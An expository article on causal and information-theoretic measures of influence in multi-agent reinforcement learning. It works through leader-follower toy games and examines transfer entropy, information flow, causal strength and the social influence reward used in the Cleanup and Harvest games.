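# Measuring how agents influence one another: causal and information-theoretic measures in multi-agent learning

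## What does it mean for one agent to influence another?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several computer programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to collect more reward. Because they share an environment, one agent's action can change what another agent does, what situation it ends up in and how much reward it gets. Measures of influence quantify these effects, mostly using information theory, the mathematics of how much one uncertain quantity reveals about another, and causal inference, the study of what would change if someone altered one thing and left the rest alone.

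Researchers measure influence for several reasons. Some reward agents for influencing one another, hoping they will learn to cooperate. Others need to divide credit among agents when a team receives a single reward. *CARGO* (2026), a training method for cooperative driving, does this by combining an agent's influence on another agent's action with that action's value to the team. Measuring influence can also show which agents rely on which, and it can expose manipulation. *CASPIAN* (2026), for instance, estimates influence between language-model agents to detect attacks that spread from one agent to the next. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) criticize developers for testing AI systems in isolation when those systems will soon interact, and they recommend tests for manipulation and collusion among groups of agents.

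### A leader and a follower

The usual model of such a setting is the Markov game. Littman proposed it in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* to replace the single-agent model, in which any other agent can only be a fixed part of the environment. A Markov game has a set of states, or possible situations, and a set of actions for each agent. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and all the agents' actions. Each agent also has its own reward function. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each agent tries to maximize its own expected return by learning a policy, which gives its probability of taking each action in each state. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025)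 uses the same definition to train language models, which are much larger agents.

We can explain most of what follows with a very small game. A leader picks left or right. A follower sees the choice, then copies it with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks the opposite. Agents in a Markov game act simultaneously, so the follower can see the leader's choice only through the state, and the game takes two steps. Only the leader's action matters at the first step, and the next state records it, while only the follower's action matters at the second step. Both agents get a reward of 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. The reward arrives one step after the start, so each agent's expected return is 0.9γ.

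The reward for matching is extrinsic because it comes from the task itself. A designer can add an intrinsic reward to shape what the agents learn. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) train agents on a weighted sum of the two, αe + βc, where e is the extrinsic reward and c is the intrinsic reward. Their intrinsic reward, the social influence reward, rewards an agent for actions that shift other agents' action probabilities.

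A measurement of influence, such as the figure of 0.9, applies only to the policies the agents had when it was taken. If every other agent's policy stays frozen, the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, but as Garrido-Merchán (2026) stresses in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, this stops being true once the others are learning too. A follower in the middle of training might copy with probability 0.6 now and 0.9 a thousand rounds later.

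### Measuring the link in bits

How closely are the leader's and the follower's actions tied together? Information theory answers in bits, and it starts from uncertainty. Weissman (2024), in *Entropy, Relative Entropy, and Mutual Information*, defines the surprise of an outcome with probability p as log(1/p), with logarithms to base 2, so that rarer outcomes are more surprising. The entropy of a variable X is its average surprise:

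H(X) = Σ p(x) log(1/p(x))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The entropy of two outcomes with probabilities q and 1 − q is often written as H(q). For the follower's probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, H(0.1) = 0.469 bits.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler, and also known as relative entropy) measures how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q:

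D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Suppose the leader chooses by tossing a fair coin, and over many rounds the follower goes left and right equally often. After seeing the leader go right, the follower goes left with probability 0.1 and right with probability 0.9. The divergence of these probabilities from the even split is 0.531 bits. Swapping the two distributions in the formula gives 0.737 bits, so KL divergence is a distance only in a loose sense.

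Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. It also equals a difference of entropies:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains about Y once X is known. When the leader chooses by tossing a coin, the follower's action has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the leader's action reduces this to H(0.1) = 0.469 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. This equals the KL divergence above because mutual information is the average of that divergence over the leader's possible actions, and here both actions give the same value. The follower is equivalent to a binary symmetric channel that flips one bit in ten, which MacKay uses as an opening example of imperfect communication in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*.

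Two properties of mutual information matter when it is used to measure influence. First, it is symmetric, so observing the follower gives 0.531 bits of information about the leader, even though the follower has no effect on the leader. Second, it depends on how often the leader chooses each action. If the leader goes right nine times out of ten, the mutual information drops to about 0.211 bits, and if the leader always goes right, it drops to zero, even though the follower's policy stays the same.

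Agents in a shared environment also react to the same things, and for that there is conditional mutual information:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

Conditional mutual information measures how much Y adds about X when Z is already known. In a variant of the example, the follower cannot see the leader, but both see a lamp that lights up at random on the left or right. The leader always goes to the lit side, and the follower goes there with probability 0.9. A record of their actions would look just like one from the original game, and the mutual information is again 0.531 bits. The mutual information conditional on the lamp is zero.

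### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

In the lamp example, nothing the leader does affects the follower, but we can't tell this from the record of actions alone. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) builds on computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. The lowest level covers questions about association, which we can answer by observation. The next level covers interventions, and the highest covers counterfactuals. Each step up requires stronger assumptions about how the system works.

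An observer of either version of the game sees the follower go right 90% of the time when the leader goes right. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside, which cuts it off from whatever normally determines it. In the original game, the follower goes right with probability 0.1 when the leader is forced left and 0.9 when the leader is forced right. In the lamp version, the probability is 0.5 either way. Intervening in the original game gives the same probabilities even if the leader always goes right of its own accord, the case where mutual information was zero.

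Causal influence is the change in one agent's behaviour, state or return that comes from changing another agent's action and holding the rest fixed. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that work as a team. It compares the teammate's future after the action an agent took with that after alternative actions, starting from the same state and keeping the other agents' actions at that moment unchanged. It does not rely on records of past play, since an action may go together with a certain future only because the agent tends to take it in states that were already leading there.

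A counterfactual question is about one particular occasion. For example, if the leader and the follower both went right, would the follower have gone left if the leader had gone left? The standard method, as Hammond, Fox and colleagues describe it, uses what happened to update the probabilities of the hidden chance factors (abduction), sets the leader's action to left (action), and then works out what the follower would have done (prediction).

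The follower's policy allows different answers about what it would have done if the leader had gone left. The follower might choose before each round whether to copy the leader, with probability 0.9, or oppose it, with probability 0.1. Since both went right, it must have chosen to copy, so it would certainly have gone left. Or it might make two separate random draws, one for each move the leader could make. Its actual move then reveals nothing about its draw for the leader going left, so it would have gone left with probability 0.9. No experiment that forces the leader's action can distinguish these two followers, because both respond to each forced action with the same probabilities.

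We can avoid this difficulty by comparing the follower's action probabilities and ignoring its actual move. Jaques and colleagues do this by replacing one agent's action with another it could have taken in the same situation, then computing how the other agent's action probabilities would change. They hold fixed what the other agent observes and its internal memory. They call this a counterfactual because it concerns one specific situation, whereas an intervention estimates an effect in general. The choice of name matters less here than what is held fixed. The method needs no abduction, because they built the agents and can store every relevant variable. For the follower, the comparison is again between 0.1 and 0.9.

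### Influence, dependence and intent

The everyday word "influence" combines three questions: whether the other agent acts differently, whether it fares differently, and whether the influencer acted in order to bring that about. The answer can be yes to one and no to another, even in a game as small as this one.

In the matching game, the leader strongly influences the follower's behaviour, changing its probability of going right by 0.8. Yet the follower's expected reward is 0.9 whether the leader goes left or right. Now suppose the payoffs are different, so that the follower gets 1 whenever the leader goes right, regardless of its own action, and it has learned to ignore the leader. In this case, the leader has no influence on the follower's behaviour but complete control over its reward.

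Dependence is how far an agent's behaviour or return varies with what another agent does or could do. In the earlier matching game with a coin-tossing leader, if the leader can also hide its choice, doing so forces the follower to guess, and the follower then matches only half the time. The follower's return therefore depends on the leader keeping its choice visible, but comparing the returns for left and right would not show this.

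Littman reported an early case of such dependence in a two-player soccer game on a small grid. A player that had learned against a randomly moving opponent won 99.4% of its completed games against a random opponent, 26.1% against a hand-built one, and none against an opponent that had learned specifically to beat it. The player's policy was the same in all three contests. Such dependence is normal in a Markov game because, as Garrido-Merchán notes, every agent's expected return depends on the policies of all the agents.

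The size of an influence also doesn't indicate whether it helps. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a team of predators chasing prey. One predator gives way to a teammate, which has little visible effect at first but lets the teammate reach a better position for the capture some steps later. Another predator greatly changes its teammate's route and spoils the chance of a catch.

We cannot tell who depends on whom from a record of everyone's rewards alone. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves this with two agents that each output 0 or 1 at random. In one system the reward equals the first agent's output, and in the other it equals the second agent's. The policies and the distribution of rewards are the same in both systems, but the first agent affects the reward only in the first. Assigning credit therefore requires knowing,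 or finding out by experiment, how the actions affect the reward.

An agent intends an effect when it acts as it does at least partly to bring about that effect. Suppose two leaders both always go right. The first gets a reward of 1 for going right, whatever the follower does. The second gets a reward of 1 only if the follower goes right, and it goes right because the follower will probably copy it. The follower responds identically to both leaders, so any measure based only on the follower's response gives them the same score. But if the follower stopped copying, only the first leader would still have its reason to go right. Researchers have formally defined intent and manipulation separately from social influence, often using the same kind of causal model.

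## When is a statistical link between two agents a causal influence?

When agents act repeatedly, the order of their actions gives a clue about influence that a single round does not. A follower can only copy what a leader has already done, so the leader's past should help predict the follower's next action, while the follower's past should not help predict the leader's. Granger causality, transfer entropy and directed information all build on this idea. Unlike mutual information, they have a direction, and researchers often treat them as measures of causation. *Goal Discovery with Causal Capacity for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, uses transfer entropy as the basis for its measure of the causal effect of an agent's actions. But all three can be positive when there is no influence, and zero when one agent completely determines what the other does.

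### Predicting one agent from another's past

Granger causality is the oldest of these measures and goes back to a 1969 paper by the economist Clive Granger. An analyst fits two models that predict Y's next value. The restricted model uses only Y's own past, and the full model adds X's past. If the full model makes smaller errors, X "Granger-causes" Y. One version of the measure is the relative increase in the variance of the errors when the analyst leaves X out:

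F = (σ²(restricted) − σ²(full)) / σ²(full)

According to *Building causation links in stochastic nonlinear systems from data* (2025), Granger held that his method misses some aspects of causality but is still worth using in empirical tests.

Transfer entropy, which Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, proposed for systems that need not be linear, measures the improvement in bits:

T(X→Y) = Σ p(y′, y⁻, x⁻) log [p(y′|y⁻, x⁻) / p(y′|y⁻)]

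Here y′ is Y's next action, and y⁻ and x⁻ are the recent actions of Y and X. The analyst chooses how far back each history goes. The formula is a conditional mutual information, I(Y′;X⁻|Y⁻), so it measures how many bits of information X's past adds about Y's next action once Y's past is known. For jointly normal variables, the transfer entropy equals ½ log₂(1 + F). If leaving out X doubles the error variance, F is 1 and the transfer entropy is half a bit.

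Directed information adds up such terms over a whole sequence:

Σₜ I(X₁…Xₜ; Yₜ | Y₁…Yₜ₋₁)

The sum includes X's action at time t, so it also counts links between simultaneous actions. *Directed Information* (2026) separates these links out as an instantaneous term. In a Markov game, agents choose their actions at the same time, so an instantaneous link cannot come from one agent reacting to the other's current move.

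Suppose the leader tosses a fair coin every round, and the follower copies the result one round later with probability 0.9. The follower's own past does not help predict its next action, so the transfer entropy from leader to follower is 1 − H(0.1) = 0.531 bits. It is zero in the other direction because nothing predicts the coin. Transfer entropy identifies the influencer correctly in this case.

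### A shared cause

In a variant of the lamp example, both agents still follow a lamp and the follower cannot see the leader, but the lamp gives a new random signal every round and the follower reacts one round late. The transfer entropy is again 0.531 bits from leader to follower and zero in the other direction. This is only because the leader reacts to each signal first, and forcing the leader to move would not change what the follower does.

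Schreiber intended transfer entropy to exclude correlations that come from a common history or common input. Conditioning on Y's past removes some of these correlations, but not those caused by a common input that keeps changing, such as a lamp that sends a fresh signal every round. Schreiber therefore recommended also conditioning on any known common driver. In an example with the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient, transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath than from breath to heart, but Schreiber cautioned that both could be responding to an external trigger. *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* (2025) reports a simulation with a hidden common driver. Transfer entropy suggested that X had a long-lasting effect on Y, but intervening on X showed a much shorter effect.

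When agents learn, training itself can be the common driver. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) trained agents in separate runs and then paired their action records, so any influence they detected was false. They tested each pair in the usual way, comparing its transfer entropy with the values after randomly shuffling the source's actions. This test should flag about 5% of unconnected pairs, but it flagged all 2,000 pairs in a social dilemma (a game in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate) and 99.95% of pairs in a coordination game.

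Exploration caused these false alarms. Agents in training often start by acting at random and become more predictable on a schedule, so one agent's actions indicate how far training has progressed. This helps predict the actions of any other agent on a similar schedule. Discarding the first 8,000 of 12,000 rounds reduced the false alarm rate to 3.05% in the social dilemma, but only to 11.8% in the coordination game, where many agents' behaviour was still drifting. Shuffling actions only within short blocks of training time worked better, reducing the rates to 5.25% and 5.50%. But this method still flagged too many unconnected pairs (9.8%) when the social dilemma had four learners instead of one.

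### Two agents that copy each other

Transfer entropy can also miss an influence completely. In an example from *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006), two agents start on opposite sides and each then copies the other's last move, so they swap sides every round. Each agent fully determines the other's next move, but the transfer entropy is zero in both directions. An agent on the left in one round will be on the right in the next, so its own past already predicts its next move perfectly and the other agent's past adds no information.

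Ay and Polani compare this with two agents that ignore each other and switch sides every round. Both cases produce the same record of actions, so no measure based on that record alone can distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires an intervention. If someone forces one agent to stay where it is, the other agent changes its next move in the first case but not in the second.

Because perfect copying may be unusual, *Quantifying Causal Influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) lets each agent make occasional mistakes, which in principle makes the two cases distinguishable. If each agent copies the other with probability 0.9, the paper's formulas give a transfer entropy of 0.211 bits, while an agent's action carries 0.531 bits of information about what the other does next. With a copying probability of 0.99, that information rises to 0.919 bits, but the transfer entropy falls to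 0.060 bits. It falls as copying becomes more reliable because an agent's move comes back to it two rounds later through the other agent, so its own past contains more of the other agent's behaviour.

The same thing happens in a milder form whenever the source and the receiver are correlated. For a linear system in which one variable drives another, Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava proved in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) that the Granger measure F equals the receiver's response to the source, relative to the noise, multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between source and receiver. With a correlation of 0.8, the Granger measure understates this response by 64%. In linear systems, conditioning on more variables can only widen the gap. In brain scans of ten people, the gap averaged 39% when they conditioned only on the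 receiving region, and 73% when they also conditioned on all the other regions. They calculated the responses from a fitted linear model rather than by stimulating anyone's brain, so the percentages compare two measures calculated from the same data.

### An effect that takes two

Suppose two agents each toss a coin to choose left or right, and a third agent sounds an alarm if their choices differ. The alarm is Y = X XOR Z, where X and Z are the two choices, coded as 0 or 1, and XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1.

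How much does X influence the alarm? One standard answer is the average causal effect, the difference an intervention makes to the probability of the outcome:

P(Y = 1|do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1|do(X = 0))

Whichever side we force X to take, Z chooses the other side half the time, so the alarm sounds with probability 0.5. The average causal effect is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the mutual information between X and the alarm is also zero. But given Z's choice, X's choice determines whether the alarm sounds, so I(X;Y|Z) is 1 bit.

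The average causal effect is zero here even though it uses interventions, so intervening is not enough to detect the influence. The analyst must also decide what to hold fixed, because conditioning can reveal a real link, as it does here, as well as remove a false one, as it did in the lamp example.

### Measuring by intervention

Ay and Polani's answer to these problems is information flow. They compare it to tracing water by putting dye in a river: instead of looking for correlations that are already there, the analyst sets X from outside and measures how much of that variation arrives at Y. The formula is that of mutual information, with observed probabilities replaced by the results of interventions:

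I(X→Y) = Σ p(x) Σ p(y|do(x)) log [p(y|do(x)) / Σ p(x′) p(y|do(x′))]

The sum in the denominator runs over all of X's possible actions x′. With the lamp, the information flow from leader to follower is zero because p(y|do(x)) is the same for every x. A second version, I(X→Y|do(Z)), also sets other variables from outside. Setting the receiver's past gives an information flow of 1 bit when two agents copy each other perfectly, and zero when each merely alternates. In the alarm example, the flow from X is zero if we leave Z alone and 1 bit if we set it, as Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021) also point out in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*.

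Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues intervene on the connection between the agents instead of on the agents themselves. They draw the system as a graph with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and treat each arrow as a wire. To measure the strength of the arrow from X to Y, they cut the wire and feed Y's end with a random value that has the same distribution as X but is independent of everything else. In the alarm example, the third agent would receive X's choice from some other, randomly picked round. Causal strength is the KL divergence between the original distribution of all the variables and the distribution after the cut. If Z stands for Y's other direct causes, this comes to

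C(X→Y) = Σ p(x,y,z) log [p(y|x,z) / Σ p(x′) p(y|x′,z)]

They justify this definition with five postulates about what a measure of strength should do:

- **Causal Markov condition.** If an arrow has zero strength, the graph without it must still be able to explain all the dependencies in the data.
- **Mutual information.** If X affects Y and nothing else is going on, the strength is I(X;Y).
- **Locality.** The strength depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on the joint distribution of those causes. It does not matter how the causes came to be correlated.
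- **Lower bound.** The strength is at least I(X;Y|Z), the dependence that remains when Y's other direct causes are known.
- **Heredity.** If a set of arrows has zero strength together, so does every arrow in it.

A variant of the alarm example shows why they reject the other measures. The first agent is now a follower that copies the second, the leader, with some probability. The third agent still sounds the alarm when the first two agents' choices differ. The following values, calculated from the definitions, describe the follower's influence on the alarm. The average causal effect is a difference in probability, and the other values are in bits.

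| Measure | Follower tosses its own coin | Follower copies with probability 0.9 | Follower always copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average causal effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual information given the leader's choice | 1 | 0.469 | 0 |
| Information flow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Information flow with the leader's choice set | 1 | 0.469 | 0 |
| Causal strength | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average causal effect violates the causal Markov condition because it is zero in the first column, where no graph without an arrow from the follower could explain why the two choices together determine the alarm. Mutual information fails here too, and in the lamp example it is positive even though there is no arrow. Conditional mutual information drops to zero when the follower always copies, because the follower's choice then adds no information to the leader's. But the third agent still responds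 to the follower, since the alarm, which now never sounds, would go off half the time if the follower's choice were scrambled before reaching the third agent.

Transfer entropy and directed information are both zero for the agents that copy each other, although the postulates on locality and mutual information together require a strength of 1 bit. In the middle column, information flow without setting the leader's choice is also zero, below the required minimum of 0.469 bits. Setting the leader's choice fixes this but violates locality. If the follower instead tosses the coin and the leader copies it with probability 0.9, the information flow rises from 0.469 to 1 bit, even though the joint distribution of the three variables and the third agent's rule stay the same.

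How much this counts against information flow depends on whether one accepts locality. A designer who controls the leader may well want to know how much the follower can still affect the alarm, and when the follower usually copies the leader, that is less than a full bit. Janzing and colleagues don't insist that every reasonable measure must satisfy their postulates, and they say the right measure may depend on its purpose. The 2021 paper goes further and argues that several notions of causal influence coexist for good reasons, since each assumes a different kind of intervention.

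A set of arrows can have positive causal strength even when each arrow alone has none. If three messengers relay the leader's choice to an agent that follows the majority, each messenger's arrow has zero strength, because the other two can outvote any error, but the three together have a strength of one bit. Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2020) argue in *Direct and Indirect Effects* that causal strength cannot measure a total effect. Their example is a birth control pill that directly raises the risk of thrombosis but also lowers it by preventing pregnancy. If the two effects cancel exactly, taking the pill makes no difference to the risk, but heredity requires all the arrows together to have positive strength.

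They also criticize information-theoretic measures in general for depending on how common a cause is. Winning the lottery has a large effect on a person's spending, but so few people win that the lottery and spending share almost no information. Similarly, information flow is zero for a leader that always goes right, as mutual information was. Measures of potential influence avoid this problem because they are based on what the leader could do instead of what it usually does.

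### Prediction as a question of its own

Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, defend transfer entropy as a measure of how much knowing the source helps to predict the destination, rather than of causal effect. They measure causal effect with information flow, which captures how much changing the source would alter the destination, and they consider both measures legitimate.

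A cellular automaton illustrates the difference between transfer entropy and information flow. It is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that update at every step according to a fixed rule based on their own state and those of their two neighbours. The rule in this example produces a regular, repeating background crossed by moving patterns called gliders. Transfer entropy measures the new information a neighbour provides, so it is close to zero in the background, where each cell's own history predicts its next state. Information flow measures causal effect, and it is about as high in the background as in the gliders because changing a neighbour would change the cell in either place. The background cells are in much the same position as the two agents that copy each other.

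However, Lizier and Prokopenko also found clearly positive transfer entropy between cells two places apart, which cannot affect each other in a single step. They conclude that transfer entropy counts as a transfer only when the source is already known to be a cause, which limits this defence. An analyst should therefore establish the causes first, and only then use transfer entropy to study the information they transfer.

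James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016), in *Information Flows?*, accept that transfer entropy measures a reduction in uncertainty but reject the idea that it measures a transfer of information. In their main example, X tosses a coin at every step, and Y's next value is 1 if X and Y currently differ and 0 otherwise. The transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit. But neither X's past nor Y's past alone gives any information about Y's next value. If we start from X's past and then add Y's, Y's past appears to supply the whole bit. The single bit comes from both pasts together, but transfer entropy attributes it entirely to X.

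With three agents, the error can go the other way. In the alarm example, if both agents toss fresh coins each round and the alarm responds one round later, the transfer entropy from each agent to the alarm is zero. If we also condition on the other agent, the transfer entropy from each is 1 bit. The total apparent influence is then 2 bits, although the alarm has only 1 bit of entropy.

James and colleagues trace the problem to the common assumption that conditioning subtracts the other variable's contribution. Conditioning removes information that the two sources share, but it also adds synergistic information, which neither source provides alone. Transfer entropy is therefore the sum of X's unique information and the synergy. Separating the two would require a measure of unique information, and researchers have not agreed on one.

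The objection is strongest against dividing credit or drawing a network with one number per arrow. It is weaker as an argument that X has no influence in such cases, because switching the first agent's choice while the second agent's stays fixed always switches the alarm. Causal strength gives 1 bit for each arrow and 1 bit for both together, so its values cannot be added as shares of credit either.

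Even for a single pair of agents, a larger transfer entropy does not always mean a larger influence. Pang and Wang (2025), in *Quantifying Influence and Information Transfer in a Modified Vicsek Model*, simulated a flock in which they set the strength of every influence. Transfer entropy rose roughly in line with influence when noise was held constant. But when influence was held constant, more noise in the influencer's movements raised transfer entropy, and more noise in the follower's lowered it. A leader that explores a lot may therefore score higher than a predictable one, even if its followers respond to both in the same way.

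### What an analyst has to know first

To interpret a number from recorded behaviour causally, the analyst first needs to know what else affects both agents. If these common causes are on record, it is often possible to correct for them with what Pearl calls the back-door adjustment:

p(y|do(x)) = Σ p(y|x,u) p(u)

Here u stands for variables that X does not affect and that block every path by which a common cause could link X and Y. For example, suppose the leader and the follower each independently go to the lit side 90% of the time. In the record, the follower goes right 82% of the time after the leader goes right, and 18% of the time after it goes left. Averaging over the lamp's two equally likely positions, the probability that the follower goes right is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 whichever way the leader goes, so the leader has no effect.

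This works only because the leader sometimes goes the wrong way. If it always went to the lit side, the record would contain no rounds in which the lamp was on the left and the leader went right, and the formula can't be evaluated without them. The mutual information conditional on the lamp would then be zero whether or not the follower copied the leader. Ay and Polani describe two systems that produce identical records but would respond differently to a combination of inputs that never occurs. The information flow is 1 bit in one system and about 0.31 bits in the other.

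Conditioning on too much is also a mistake. In Papadopoulos and Psannis's social dilemma, agents can see only how many players cooperated in the last round, so all influence between them passes through that number. An analyst who mistakes it for a common cause and conditions on it will remove the influence they are trying to measure. Conditioning on too much of the receiver's own history can also hide influence. In the cellular automaton, Lizier and Prokopenko got an average transfer entropy of 0.193 bits when they conditioned on the other neighbour and 16 steps of the cell's own past. When they included only the one past step that directly affects the cell, they got 0.521 bits, almost the same as the information flow of 0.523 bits. But choosing the right variables and length of history requires already knowing most of the causal structure.

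Researchers who run their own simulations can intervene, which is easier. Jaques and colleagues' social influence reward does this inside the model. A more general method is to choose the leader's action by coin flip in some rounds. Nothing else can then influence both the leader's action and the follower's response, so the mutual information between them in those rounds is an information flow. For joint effects like the alarm, the analyst also has to set or record what the other agents do. All policies should be frozen during the test, because a follower that keeps learning while its leader acts at random may learn to stop copying it.

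## How does the social influence reward work, and what did it achieve?

In work presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019, Jaques and colleagues wanted self-interested agents to learn to cooperate. Earlier methods mostly relied on rewards written by hand for one game, or let agents see one another's rewards. An agent that can't see other agents' rewards can often still see their actions. So Jaques and colleagues measured how agents influenced one another's actions and rewarded them for that influence, expecting this to improve coordination.

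### From an action to a reward

At every step, an influencer receives αe + βc, the weighted sum of its extrinsic reward e and its social influence reward c. Suppose the leader in the matching game tosses a fair coin and has just gone right. Working out c takes four steps:

1. Take the follower's action probabilities given what the leader did. After the leader goes right, they are 0.1 for left and 0.9 for right.
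2. Replace the leader's action with a counterfactual one, keep everything else the follower knows the same, and compute the follower's probabilities again. If the leader had gone left, they would be 0.9 and 0.1.
3. Average the follower's probabilities over all the leader's possible actions, weighting each action by how likely the leader was to take it. The result is the follower's marginal policy, here 0.5 and 0.5.
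4. Pay the leader the KL divergence of the actual probabilities from the marginal ones, here 0.531 bits.

If there are several other agents, the influencer receives the sum over all of them:

c = Σⱼ D( p(aⱼ|aₖ, sⱼ, uⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ|sⱼ, uⱼ) )

Here k is the influencer, j is one of the other agents, sⱼ is what agent j observes and uⱼ is its internal memory.

The marginal policy is an average that includes the follower's response to the action the leader actually took, so it is a little misleading to describe it, as Jaques and colleagues do, as what the follower would do if it took no account of the leader. If the leader always goes right, the marginal policy is identical to the follower's actual policy, and the leader earns no influence reward however faithfully the follower copies it.

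### Why the average reward is a mutual information

Write z for the situation, meaning what the follower observes and remembers. Each time this situation comes up, the leader takes action aₖ with probability p(aₖ|z), so its expected influence reward is

Σ p(aₖ|z) Σ p(aⱼ|aₖ,z) log [p(aⱼ|aₖ,z) / p(aⱼ|z)]

The two probabilities in front of the logarithm multiply to give the joint probability of the two actions, p(aₖ,aⱼ|z). Inside the logarithm, we can multiply the top and bottom by p(aₖ|z), which gives

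Σ p(aₖ,aⱼ|z) log [p(aₖ,aⱼ|z) / (p(aₖ|z) p(aⱼ|z))]

This is the mutual information of the two actions in situation z. Averaging over situations gives the conditional mutual information I(Aₖ;Aⱼ|Z).

Jaques and colleagues reward each action separately, instead of giving every action this average, so that the leader can learn which of its actions influenced the follower. This also gives the reward a direction, which mutual information lacks.

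Conditional mutual information measures causal influence here, though not in general, because z contains every input to the follower's choice except the leader's action. Suppose both agents saw the lamp one round ago and still remember it. If z included only what the follower sees now, the leader's action would help predict the follower's choice even if the follower ignored it, and the formula would count this as influence. When z also includes the follower's memory, the formula counts influence only if the follower responds to the leader's action.

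### Rare actions earn the most

Like any mutual information, the average reward depends on how often the leader takes each action. This frequency has a much larger effect on the reward for a single action. The table below gives the leader's reward in bits when the follower copies the leader with probability 0.9.

| How often the leader goes right | Reward for going right | Reward for going left | Average reward |
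|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 90% | 0.036 | 1.786 | 0.211 |
| 99% | 0.0005 | 2.437 | 0.025 |

In the last row, the marginal policy is 0.108 for left and 0.892 for right. After the leader goes right, the follower's probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, which is almost the same, so the leader earns almost nothing. After it goes left, they are 0.9 and 0.1, and the reward is

0.9 log(0.9/0.108) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.892) = 2.44 bits

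The leader receives about 5,000 times as much social influence reward for going left as for going right, even though the follower is equally responsive in every row. The reward therefore favors surprising actions that other agents react to.

A surprising action that brings a high reward becomes less surprising as the agent learns to take it more often. A leader rewarded only for influence would go left more and more often until it chose each action half the time. At that point both actions bring the same reward, and the average reward is highest. In this respect, the influence reward resembles an exploration bonus, except that an action brings no reward if no other agent reacts to it.

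The reward also depends on whose knowledge is used to calculate the probabilities of the leader's alternative actions. The basic formula from Jaques and colleagues uses what the follower knows. Suppose an apple appears on the left in 1% of rounds, only the leader can see it, and the leader goes left exactly when it is there. Given what the follower knows, a move to the left has a probability of 1%, so the leader earns 2.44 bits for making it. Given what the leader sees, the move is certain, so the leader would earn nothing if the formula used the leader's own probabilities.

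Jaques and colleagues also tried other ways of comparing the two policies and report that the method is robust to the choice. One is pointwise mutual information, log [p(aⱼ|aₖ,z) / p(aⱼ|z)], which uses the action the follower actually took. If the leader in the last row goes left, it earns 3.06 bits when the follower copies it and loses 3.16 bits when the follower doesn't, which again averages 2.44 bits. Another is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. It can't exceed 1 bit and reduces the reward for going left to 0.52 bits. Averaging this reward no longer gives the mutual information of the two actions.

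### Two games about apples

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two existing games, Cleanup and Harvest. In both, five agents move around a grid and get 1 point for each apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and an agent can't collect apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so an area that the agents pick too quickly stops producing. Agents can also fire a beam at each other, which takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target.

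Both games are social dilemmas. An agent does better by leaving the cleaning to others or by taking every apple within reach, but even an exploited agent scores more than it would in a group where most agents defect. The group's total reward therefore indicates how well the agents have learned to cooperate.

Each agent sees part of the grid as an image and learns its own policy with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm at the time. The baseline is A3C without the influence reward. For every method, Jaques and colleagues ran a random search over settings such as the learning rate, then reported results for the best settings across five random seeds.

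### Influence through actions

In the basic version, a central program computes the reward from the other agents' policy networks. Some agents are influencers, which choose their actions first at each step, and the others can take those choices into account. Without this order, two agents choosing at the same time could each count as a cause of the other's action.

Seeing others' actions might help agents cooperate better even without an influence reward. To test this, Jaques and colleagues trained a group of agents that could see one another's actions, even outside their own field of view, but received no reward for influence. This group did better than the plain baseline, but the groups with the influence reward eventually did significantly better still.

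Recordings of a high-scoring Cleanup group suggest how the reward helped. The group's one influencer moved only when it was going after an apple, while the other agents wandered about waiting for apples to grow. When the influencer set off towards an apple that another agent couldn't see, its movement signalled the apple's presence and changed that agent's action probabilities. When it stayed where it was, an agent cleaning the river could infer that no apples had grown yet. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance of bees, and they saw a similar effect in Harvest.

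This behaviour is consistent with the principle that rare actions carry more information. The influencer stood still most of the time, so each of its movements was informative in a way that wandering about like the others would not have been. But the recordings are a case study of selected groups, so they show that such signalling can develop, but not how often it does or how much of the score it explains.

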